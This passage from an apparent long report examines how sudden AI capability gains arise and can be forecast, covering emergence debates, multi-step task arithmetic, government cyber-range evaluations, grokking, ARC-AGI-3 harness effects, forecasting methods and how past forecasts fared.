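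Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance, but they noted that this didn't let them predict where the scores would rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that researchers had created some of the reported emergent abilities by their choice of measure, but explicitly didn't claim that language models cannot have such abilities.

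The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* objects to the replacement measure. If the right sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, only one digit is wrong, so the model gets most of the credit for an answer that is off by 7,000. The objection is fair if the measure is meant to show usefulness, since a calculator has to get every digit right to be useful. This is also why the ability can improve smoothly and still become useful quite suddenly. But the measure can still give forecasters an early warning, because a model that gets most digits right is closer to adding correctly than one that produces random output.

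*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested. By then hardly anyone disputed that scoring can create a jump, but researchers still disagreed about whether any jumps remain once the scoring is smooth. The survey cites a 2025 analysis in which Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, using two snapshots of a public leaderboard with 1,186 and 4,569 models. I expect that pooling different model families hides some jumps, though. If one family improves sharply at 13 billion weights and another at 68 billion, an average over many families will rise gradually.

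### Thirty-two steps in a row

The same arithmetic applies to any long task in which every step has to succeed. If a task has 32 independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^32. The last column below shows how far an average attempt gets if it ends at the first failure.

| Success at each step | Whole task succeeds | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
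| 90% | 3% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 73% | 27.2 |

When a model is already good at single steps, a slight improvement on tests of those steps can take it from almost always failing the whole task to completing it fairly reliably. The formula still gives a steep rise rather than an instant jump. If the error rate at each step halved every year, whole-task success would go from 3% to 19%, 45% and 67% over three years, which leaves some time to notice the change.

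The steps of a real task are rarely independent. If attempts tend to go well or badly as a whole, more of them succeed than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where all 32 steps succeed or fail together, a 90% success rate at each step means a 90% success rate for the whole task.

A single hard step has the opposite effect. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of 31 steps and 10% of the time on the remaining one. Its average success per step is 96%, from which the formula would give 29% for the whole task, but the true rate is 7%. If the next model masters the hard step, whole-task success jumps to about 73% while the average per step rises by less than three points, so the average would have given little warning of the jump.

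The ability to repair mistakes matters even more. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, notices every failure and can try once more, it succeeds at 99% of steps. Its whole-task success rises from 3% to 73%, even though it is no better at performing each step on the first try. If it notices only half of its failures, whole-task success rises only to 16%. Noticing mistakes is useful in almost any long task, so progress in that one skill could make many abilities possible at about the same time. But some mistakes can't be repaired, such as when an intruder sets off an alarm.

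### The simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a 32-step task of this kind called "The Last Ones". It simulates an attack on a company network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

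In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran the same task on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives figures for the strongest American models. The third column below is calculated from the average number of steps, assuming that steps are equal and independent and that errors are not repaired.

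| Model | Average steps | Finishes the formula predicts in 10 attempts | Actual finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 8.0 | 6 and 7 |

With only ten attempts, chance could easily explain any one of these shortfalls. But the formula predicts too many finishes in every row, as one would expect if a few steps are much harder than the rest. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups them into nine milestones, and the models could retry until they had used their budget of 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write).

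The average number of steps is the better measure for forecasting. The blog post *How good is Mythos?* points out that nobody could have fitted a trend to completions, because every older model had finished zero times. The post finds that Mythos Preview's average number of steps was only slightly above the earlier trend, though there are few data points. It also notes that the best attempt by Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28.

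Risk depends on whether someone can complete an attack. An attacker whose model finishes 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. The average number of steps completed doesn't measure this chance, because a model that always stops at step 22 can have the same average as one that sometimes finishes.

The first completion is still a poor warning sign. When it occurs depends partly on how many attempts the testers make. A model that finishes 20% of the time would fail ten attempts in a row about one time in nine, so the zero for Opus 4.6 doesn't prove that it couldn't finish. The measure also covers only models working alone. A person able to supply the four missing steps could have used Opus 4.6's best attempt to complete an attack before any model finished unaided. Reporting both the completion rate at a stated budget and the furthest point that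 any attempt reached would be more informative than reporting either alone.

Model release dates are also an imperfect guide to when an ability jumps. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second range that the April version had not. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a large gain doesn't always need a new model release. None of these results shows that a model can break into a well-defended company, because the simulated network has no active defenders and the models aren't penalized for setting off alerts.

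### Sudden changes inside training

Smooth progress can look sudden because of how a test is scored or because a task requires several steps in a row to go right. There is also evidence that networks themselves sometimes change abruptly, though much of it comes from models far smaller than today's.

The best-known case is grokking, or delayed generalisation. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders, holding back part of the table of answers. The networks got nearly all the training examples right within about a thousand steps. They took up to a million steps to do as well on the held-back examples, and most of that improvement came in a late, steep rise. Someone who stopped training before that rise would have concluded that the networks could only memorise.

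In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer network that had grokked addition of this kind. They found that the mechanism for the general method had developed steadily while the test score stayed flat. The score rose late because the network first had to shed the answers it had memorised. So even here a smooth measure of progress existed, but the researchers had to know which method the network would end up using in order to construct it.

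One example in larger models is the formation of circuits that copy earlier patterns, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022 as induction heads. If "Marie Curie" occurs earlier in a text, such a circuit makes "Curie" more likely after the next "Marie". The circuits form within a short stretch of training, when the loss curve shows a bump and the model gets much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues saw this in models of up to 13 billion weights, although their evidence that the circuits cause the improvement is strongest for small models. The transition is real, but it happens early in training at every size they tried above one layer, so it can't explain why a model with 175 billion weights can add and one with 13 billion can't.

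One possible explanation is that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) tracks models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights through training. On several tests, including the exam-style MMLU, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, then rose. That value was about the same for all three sizes. The pattern persisted when Du and colleagues used a continuous measure, the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. This is direct evidence against the idea that sudden gains come only from how tests are scored, though the results show a change in slope more than a sudden jump. The survey also cites two models with matching loss but very different abilities, so loss does not fully predict what a model can do.

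Some tasks require a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that a network with fewer layers can't solve at all, however it is scored. The limit matters less for a model that can write out intermediate steps, because it can spread a long calculation over many passes through the same layers. Training data can impose limits too. The survey describes experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025) that mixed web text with invented biographies. Below a critical share of biographies, the model memorised essentially none of them, even when each fact appeared thousands of times.

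Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, some networks learned to add the longer numbers and others did not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size.

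A graph with one training run at each model size would show a jump where the next larger run happened to fall in the successful group instead of the failing one. With different random seeds, the jump would appear at another size, or the curve would look smooth. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of loss.

They found the same split in language models, but only in small ones. They took a model with half a billion weights, reset its final attention layer and output layer 80 times, and retrained it each time on news text with some exam questions mixed in. With 5% exam questions, nearly every run scored close to zero. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around the level of random guessing or better. The runs near zero mostly failed to answer in the required multiple-choice format. Following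 that format is a rather modest skill, so the result is weak evidence that chance decides whether a frontier model can carry out an attack.

If the finding holds at larger scales, an ability missing from one frontier model could have been present in another trained in the same way. This would make forecasting harder, because a developer trains a frontier model once, or at most a few times, so the public record contains only one training run at each size. But Zhao and colleagues also found that some networks succeeded at sizes well below the one where most did, so training small models repeatedly could reveal an ability early.

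The evidence on grokking's mechanism, minimum depth and random seeds comes only from small models. So does the evidence in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), which reports abrupt internal changes without relying on test scores. The survey mentions a 2025 experiment that produced grokking on questions about real-world facts instead of the usual toy arithmetic. *LLM360 K2* (2025) tracks a larger model, with 65 billion weights, and reports that abilities may emerge and disappear during training. It describes this finding as preliminary, and it uses questions chosen because the finished model answered them correctly at least 90% of the time, which makes large gains likely. Nobody has publicly shown a sudden internal change producing a dangerous ability in a frontier model.

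### Two scores on the same day

The most dramatic jump on a well-known test in 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the test came out in March, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another.

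Part of the steepness comes from the scoring. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each completed level is the square of the player's efficiency compared with a human benchmark. A model that needs 100 actions where the human needs 10 gets 1% for that level. If a model completed every level, a score of 0.5% would mean it used about 14 times as many actions as the human, and 62.7% would mean about 1.3 times as many. Moving from the first to the second would raise the score 125-fold but efficiency only 11-fold. Weak models fail most levels outright, so the actual rise comes from both completing more levels and using fewer actions.

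The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, so the difference is due to elicitation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its result at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

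But the harness can't fully explain Astra's score. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the same Standard harness, about an eighth of Astra's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that Sol's scores tripled when the company gave it retained reasoning and condensed histories. Tripling the 7.8% would bring it to about 23%, still far below Astra's score.

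OpenAI's July result does change the date one should give for the ability. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with the two settings. A forecaster who relied on the leaderboard would have thought no model could finish that game, when one already in use could. Other kinds of AI system had also done better than the March score suggests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a purpose-built learning system scored 12.58% on a preview of the test in July 2025, although the preview used a different set of games.

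So Astra brought a large gain in ability, better elicitation made the gain look larger, and the squared score made it look steeper still. Measuring a trend requires a fixed harness, but judging what people can do with a model requires the best harness available to them. A company can improve that harness at any time without training a model.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the history of technology

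These cases bear on an older dispute over whether AI as a whole will change the world gradually or abruptly. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected world economic output to double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. His main argument is that many people are trying to build useful AI, so before anyone builds a system with an enormous effect, someone will have built a slightly worse one with an effect only slightly smaller. Sudden leaps should be rare where competition is strong, because competitors will already have made the easy gains.

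Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects more abrupt change. One of his arguments compares humans with chimpanzees. The human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a broadly similar design, yet only humans went to the Moon. If modest changes to a brain can matter that much, modest changes to an AI system might too. Christiano replied that evolution never selected for the ability to build a civilisation, so it missed large gains. He argued that AI companies constantly select for usefulness and should pick up such gains as they become available.

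Yudkowsky also compares self-improving AI with a nuclear pile. If the average number of neutrons from each fission that trigger another fission rises gradually from just below one to just above it, the reaction switches from fading to growing. This argument bears more directly on AI in 2026 than the one from chimpanzees, because the corresponding number for AI research is the strength of the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate. It shows that a smooth change can produce an abrupt result, but not that AI research is near the critical point.

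The evidence so far from broad measures favors Christiano. Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, and frontier companies were earning large and fast-growing revenues well before any AI could replace their own researchers. But his argument is about AI's total usefulness. Steady revenue growth is little help in predicting when a model will first complete a particular attack, and many such abilities could arrive abruptly during a gradual economic takeoff.

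Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one forecast to disagree about. In 2021 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores. The result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence. It is also better evidence about when AI would reach gold than about whether progress is sudden or smooth, because a DeepMind system had come within one point of gold a year earlier, though with far more time than human contestants get.

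*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for abrupt progress in the history of technology. It lists ten events that clearly produced more than a century's progress at the previous rate on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons made about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate in energy released per unit of weight, but AI Impacts did not find a clear jump in energy per dollar, so here too, whether there was a discontinuity depends on the measure.

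Large leaps therefore happen, but they are uncommon even among cases that researchers chose partly because they seemed likely to contain one. The study found no jump of ten or more years' progress in either of its best-known AI cases, which were the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a famous contest in 2012.

This is evidence against an enormous leap in a general measure of AI, but much weaker evidence against a risky leap. The study measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equals, and AI's earlier progress has been very fast. At the recent pace of Epoch's index, ten years of progress would be about 140 points, more than three times the rise from GPT-4 to Astra. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend, far too small a jump for the study to count, yet it was the first model to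 finish AISI's simulated attack.

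## Predicting an ability that no model yet has

A forecaster can extend a trend only if the score has started to move. Suppose models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights all get about 25% on a test with four options per question, which is what guessing would give. Those scores are equally consistent with the ability appearing in the next model and with it never appearing. A smoother measure, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, sometimes reveals hidden progress. But Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored two tests this way and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise.

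Forecasting gets much easier once scores on a task have begun to rise. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has predicted scores at that stage for a model trained with 1,000 times the compute of the models used for the forecast. They knew of no method that worked before the rise. Researchers have therefore looked for information outside the ordinary score, such as how a weak model responds to extra training, what else it can do, how its internal workings change, and whether it ever succeeds in thousands of attempts.

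### Fine-tuning weaker models on the task

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that a model too weak to do a task from a prompt can often do it after fine-tuning. When they used more examples, the ability appeared in even weaker models.

They describe the score as a flat line that turns upwards:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0).

L is the model's pretraining loss, which falls as models improve. B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the score starts to rise, and A is the slope of the rise. A model whose loss is still above E scores B. Fine-tuning on more examples raises E, and for D examples the relation is

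E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C,

where k, a and C are constants that they fit to many fine-tuning runs. To make a forecast, they follow this curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. They can't go all the way to zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, but within a reasonable range the exact number made little difference. The result is the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning. A scaling law then converts that loss into training compute.

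Snell and colleagues tried this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the curve to training snapshots of the 3-billion-weight model, which scored at or near chance on four tests, and compared the forecasts with the results of the 7- and 13-billion-weight models. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the strongest snapshots to see how early the method would have worked. The last column below converts the forecasts' lead in compute into time, assuming training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, which is within the range Cunningham and colleagues cite.

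| Test | Lead in training compute | Approximate lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3× | 12 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9× | 11 months |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 2.3× | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9× | 5 months |

If better methods also triple effective compute each year, the leads shrink to between three and seven months.

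That is much better than nothing, though the accuracy may be somewhat overstated, because Snell and colleagues compared several possible curves on the same four tests and preferred the one that did best there. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though forecasts from both weaker and stronger snapshots succeeded.

An error of 0.1 in the loss can also be large in practice. A further experiment used Meta's LLaMA 2 models to forecast success on APPS, a hard programming test on which the largest of them, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16% of the problems. In the forecast, the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast without training a larger model on the same data. The loss at the forecast point was only about 0.15 lower than that of the 70-billion model, so an error of 0.1, which would have counted as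 a success in the main test, would make the forecast model size wrong by nearly a factor of three.

Training examples are also a problem for dangerous abilities. The most informative fine-tuning runs often used a few hundred examples. Anyone can collect that many for school mathematics, but a few hundred complete worked examples of intrusions into defended networks would be hard to collect and risky to keep. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on one task may help less when an agent has to combine many skills.

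The method also assumes that future models differ from present ones mainly in their pretraining loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which post-training drew out latent abilities, so models with similar training compute performed very differently. If an ability arrives through reinforcement learning after pretraining, the pretraining loss may not change.

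### Using other abilities as predictors

A model that can't do one task can do many others, and its performance on those may show how close it is to doing the first. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 open models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes.

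They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of the scores that account for the most variation between models. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. A second that emphasises mathematics and programming, and a third that mostly reflects programming, brought the total to about 97%. Three numbers per model therefore preserve nearly all the information in the eight scores.

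Within a family, these numbers rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Some families get more ability than others from the same compute, but Ruan and colleagues assume that two models with the same three numbers will do equally well on a new task, whoever trained them. This lets them fit one curve to models from many developers:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃.

Here p is the success rate on the new task, S₁ to S₃ are the three numbers, and α and the βs are constants. This is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use for their index, with three kinds of ability instead of one.

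They tested this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the last two, they fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2, then forecast the scores of the 30 stronger models. Many of the 47 were already nearly perfect at the arithmetic tasks, which would have made the forecast trivial, so for those tasks they lowered the limit to a quarter of that compute. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The forecasts were accurate on all four tasks, and much more accurate than forecasts from training compute or model size alone. They used the same approach to predict GPT-4's overall score on two tests of AI agents from the scores of weaker models.

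This is impressive, but it doesn't quite solve the original problem, because some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance and the forecast depends on their scores. Suppose a single number S measures ability, and two models one unit apart get 1 and 3 questions right out of 100. Extending the S-shaped curve puts the 50% mark about four units above the first model. If the second model had got 2 right instead of 3, the mark would be six and a half units above the first. One answer therefore changes the forecast by more than half. If both models had scored zero, there would be no slope to extend. Pooling many models reduces this noise, which is partly why the method works as well as it does.

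Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the method with an alternative that models the effect of size separately and allows for errors in the scores. The alternative more accurately predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit. Kearns argues that the main factor in Ruan's analysis is largely a stand-in for model size. It must capture something else too, since size alone gave much worse forecasts. But the criticism matters for anyone who wants to interpret the three numbers as separate abilities, because a small model with unusual training might not fit the pattern.

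### How often forecasts from loss fail

A more common approach predicts the task score from pretraining loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18, or 39%, followed a simple law closely. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or too flat to extrapolate.

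The 39% is the share of tasks that fit one particular kind of curve, not a success rate for forecasts in general. A sudden rise counts as irregular here, although an S-shaped curve might fit it quite well. Some of the irregularity also comes from how the experiments were set up. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean law in another group's, which used a different number of answer choices. On a reading test called BoolQ, the other group's results showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, while Gadre's results covered a wider range and did show one. Changing the text on which researchers measure the loss can also affect the results, and in one case it reversed which of two training datasets seemed to produce the better model.

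So a task that looks unpredictable may only need a better experiment. But a forecaster with one set of models cannot tell whether the task is unpredictable or the experiment is inadequate.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trace much of the trouble to an earlier step, the scaling law for the loss itself. They trained tiny models, with 4 to 34 million weights, and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, much more than larger ones, so a careless small experiment can hide a real pattern.

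Careful tuning can therefore rescue forecasts of the loss, though this later paper also warns that small errors compound when the forecasts are extended to much larger models. Tuning helps less with forecasting abilities. The paper relies on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. That evidence supports Snell and colleagues' use of snapshots of one model in place of several separate models, but it isn't enough to predict what those abilities will be.

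### Watching for internal precursors

All these methods use only a model's scores. Forecasters could also look inside the model during training for a component that the ability will need.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small models from a public collection called Pythia, with ten training runs at each of five sizes, differing only in random seed. On a simple task of repeating an earlier pattern, all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights, but at smaller sizes some never did. Those that succeeded did so at widely different points in training, and each time the probability of the right answer jumped within a short interval.

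The jumps coincided with changes in the models' attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier words it draws on when predicting the next. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from a snapshot just after the jump into the snapshot from just before it. The earlier snapshot could then do most of what the later one could. This is good evidence that the main obstacle was learning which earlier words to draw on. But the patterns appeared at about the same time as the ability, so watching for them would have given hardly any warning.

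A forecaster needs a component of the ability that forms before the ability itself. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses a component that researchers already knew about. The preprint studies copying from earlier text, an ability that Olsson and colleagues had traced to induction heads. To continue a second "Marie" with "Curie", a network has to register that "Curie" directly followed the first "Marie". It does this with a head that attends to the immediately preceding word, and that head forms before the induction heads.

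Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. The networks learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The precursor crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the networks crossed it in almost exactly the order in which they later learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice.

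Howe then applied a fixed rule to new networks, predicting that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was right for all ten networks with a wider design and for nine of the ten trained on a different artificial language.

These numbers make the forecast look better than it is. Someone who knew the range from earlier runs could have guessed 6,500 steps for each of the original 30 networks and been off by at most about 900. The precursor improves greatly on that guess, but part of the forecast's precision comes from having trained many nearly identical networks, which a frontier developer can't afford to do.

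In one of the two further failures of the rule that Howe reports, halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability. A proportional rule, that the ability appears after about 1.19 times as many steps as the precursor, survived this change and held in all five new runs that Howe used to check it. If it applied to a large model whose precursor appeared ten weeks into training, the ability would follow about two weeks later, which is enough time to arrange a test but hardly enough to build safeguards.

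The other failure was false alarms. Howe constructed a language in which looking at the preceding word is useful in itself, and trained ten networks in a way that prevented them from learning to copy. The precursor gave a false alarm in all ten. Also requiring a slight early improvement in copying removed the false alarms, but the forecaster then needs a test of the ability as well as a probe of the network.

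In public models from three families, the precursor also appeared before the ability, but these runs can't show whether it predicts when the ability will appear in an individual run. Nobody has shown that the method works at frontier scale. Howe points out that most abilities people worry about have no known precursor, and that a frontier developer has a single training run and no comparable runs in which the ability could not form. Without such runs, nobody can measure the false-alarm rate. Howe recorded the predictions publicly before running the experiments, which makes them more credible, although no outside party held the record.

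### Looking for rare successes

A model that scores zero on a test may still succeed very occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The same formula limits how high p can plausibly be after a run of failures (at the usual 95% level). The limit is 26% after ten failures, 3% after 100, and 0.1% after about 3,000.

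Testing each model many times can reveal a trend sooner. If the success rate rises tenfold with each generation of models, from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1% and 10%, a tester who makes 100 attempts with each model will probably see no successes until the third generation. A tester who makes 30,000 attempts should see about 3 successes with the first generation and 30 with the second, and can then extrapolate the trend. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists a method based on this principle, PASSUNTIL, in which testers keep sampling until the model passes.

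This works only if a computer can check each attempt with little compute and guessing rarely succeeds. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and extra attempts add no information. Long tasks also use many tokens. In AISI's simulated network attack, each attempt could use up to 100 million, so 3,000 attempts could use up to 300 billion.

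Testers can also spend the extra computing time on a single attempt, by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Ruan and colleagues found that on school mathematics, the gain from writing out the reasoning grew strongly as models got better. So if a weak model still fails when given plenty of time, that is only modest evidence that a stronger one will fail too.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extend sampling to forecast events too rare to appear in the test. A company may try a thousand prompts before release, and users will then send billions. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model responds in some unwanted way, even if it never did, and then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

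If we write the probability as 10^(−d), d = 6 means one in a million. The method assumes that, for the worst prompts, d shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst prompt in 100 has d = 6 and the worst in 1,000 has d = 4, the factor is two thirds. Then d should be about 2.7 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of roughly one in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

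Their main test concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used two of Anthropic's Claude models and the corresponding base models, which have had only pretraining. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, 72% did. The average error was much larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the worst ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

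These forecasts concern heavier use of the same model, not a future model. They cover responses the model can already produce, if only rarely, rather than skills it lacks. Predicting a new ability would require measuring the rare success rates of several successive models and extending the trend, which the paper doesn't try. The paper also assumes that real users send the same kinds of prompt as the testers, so an attacker who learns from each refusal would probably succeed more often than forecast.

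### Abilities without a test

Each of these methods starts from an ability that someone has named and can test for. Snell and colleagues need examples of the task, Ruan and colleagues need scores on it, Howe needs to know which circuit the ability will use, and Jones and colleagues need a way to recognise the behaviour when it occurs. None of these methods would have predicted learning from the prompt before anyone thought to measure it. They are also weak at predicting abilities that combine familiar ones in unexpected ways, since each part could look ordinary on its own test.

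A detector that reacted to any new internal structure, whatever its function, would fill part of this gap. Howe tried one on networks that showed delayed generalisation. At first it seemed to give a median of 34,200 steps of warning, far more than the other signals. But it failed a confirmation test with criteria set in advance, raising false alarms on new runs. It had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training procedure, not the approaching ability.

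None of these studies reports that a laboratory has used its method to judge whether an upcoming model will have a dangerous ability. Jones and colleagues come closest, since most of them worked at Anthropic and they propose using their forecasts to inform release decisions, but their paper describes only experiments. OpenAI's forecast over a thousandfold increase in compute was for scores that had already begun to rise. Laboratories may well run such forecasts without publishing them, particularly for weapons, where the test questions are sensitive.

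## How past forecasts turned out

Few forecasts of AI abilities have reached their target dates, so few can be scored. Sarma and colleagues list this shortage among the field's main weaknesses, because without resolved forecasts it is hard to tell whose probabilities to trust. Most of the forecasts that have resolved were about test scores one to three years ahead. They also aren't a fair sample, since large misses attract more attention than forecasts that were about right.

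### Forecasts of test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had forecasters on the platform Hypermind predict the best scores on four benchmarks by the following June. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs forecasting tournaments and studies their accuracy, asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in such tournaments) whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2026 FRI asked a panel of experts about METR's time horizon at 80% success.

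In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes how AI might develop over the following years and includes many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded the predictions for 2025 and compared some of them with the results of a forecasting survey called AI 2025.

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
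| Olympiad gold by 2025 | FRI superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | Gold-level scores in July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | FRI experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance | Gold-level scores in July 2025 |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by end of 2025 | AI 2025 survey | 88% | 81% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | FRI panel, 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May |

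The MATH forecast was the furthest off: forecasters expected the score to nearly double in ten months, but it rose about sevenfold. Most of the rise came from Google's Minerva model in the last days before the deadline. Progress was slower than forecast on another of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, which measured how well image recognition resists deliberately altered pictures.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, also improved more slowly than forecasters expected. The score was 72% when *AI 2027* came out, and percentages usually move less near the top of a test than in the middle, but this explains only part of the shortfall. On the log-odds scale that capability indexes use, MATH gained about four times as much as forecasters had predicted, while SWE-bench gained about a sixth as much as *AI 2027* predicted for mid-2025. Because forecasters missed in both directions, it isn't safe to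 adjust a forecast for a single test by assuming that people always underestimate AI.

The experts had given the olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had, so it counts more heavily against the superforecasters. Christiano's 8% was close to the experts' figure. The superforecasters' good record on other subjects evidently didn't make up for knowing less about AI here, although one event can't establish a general difference between the groups.

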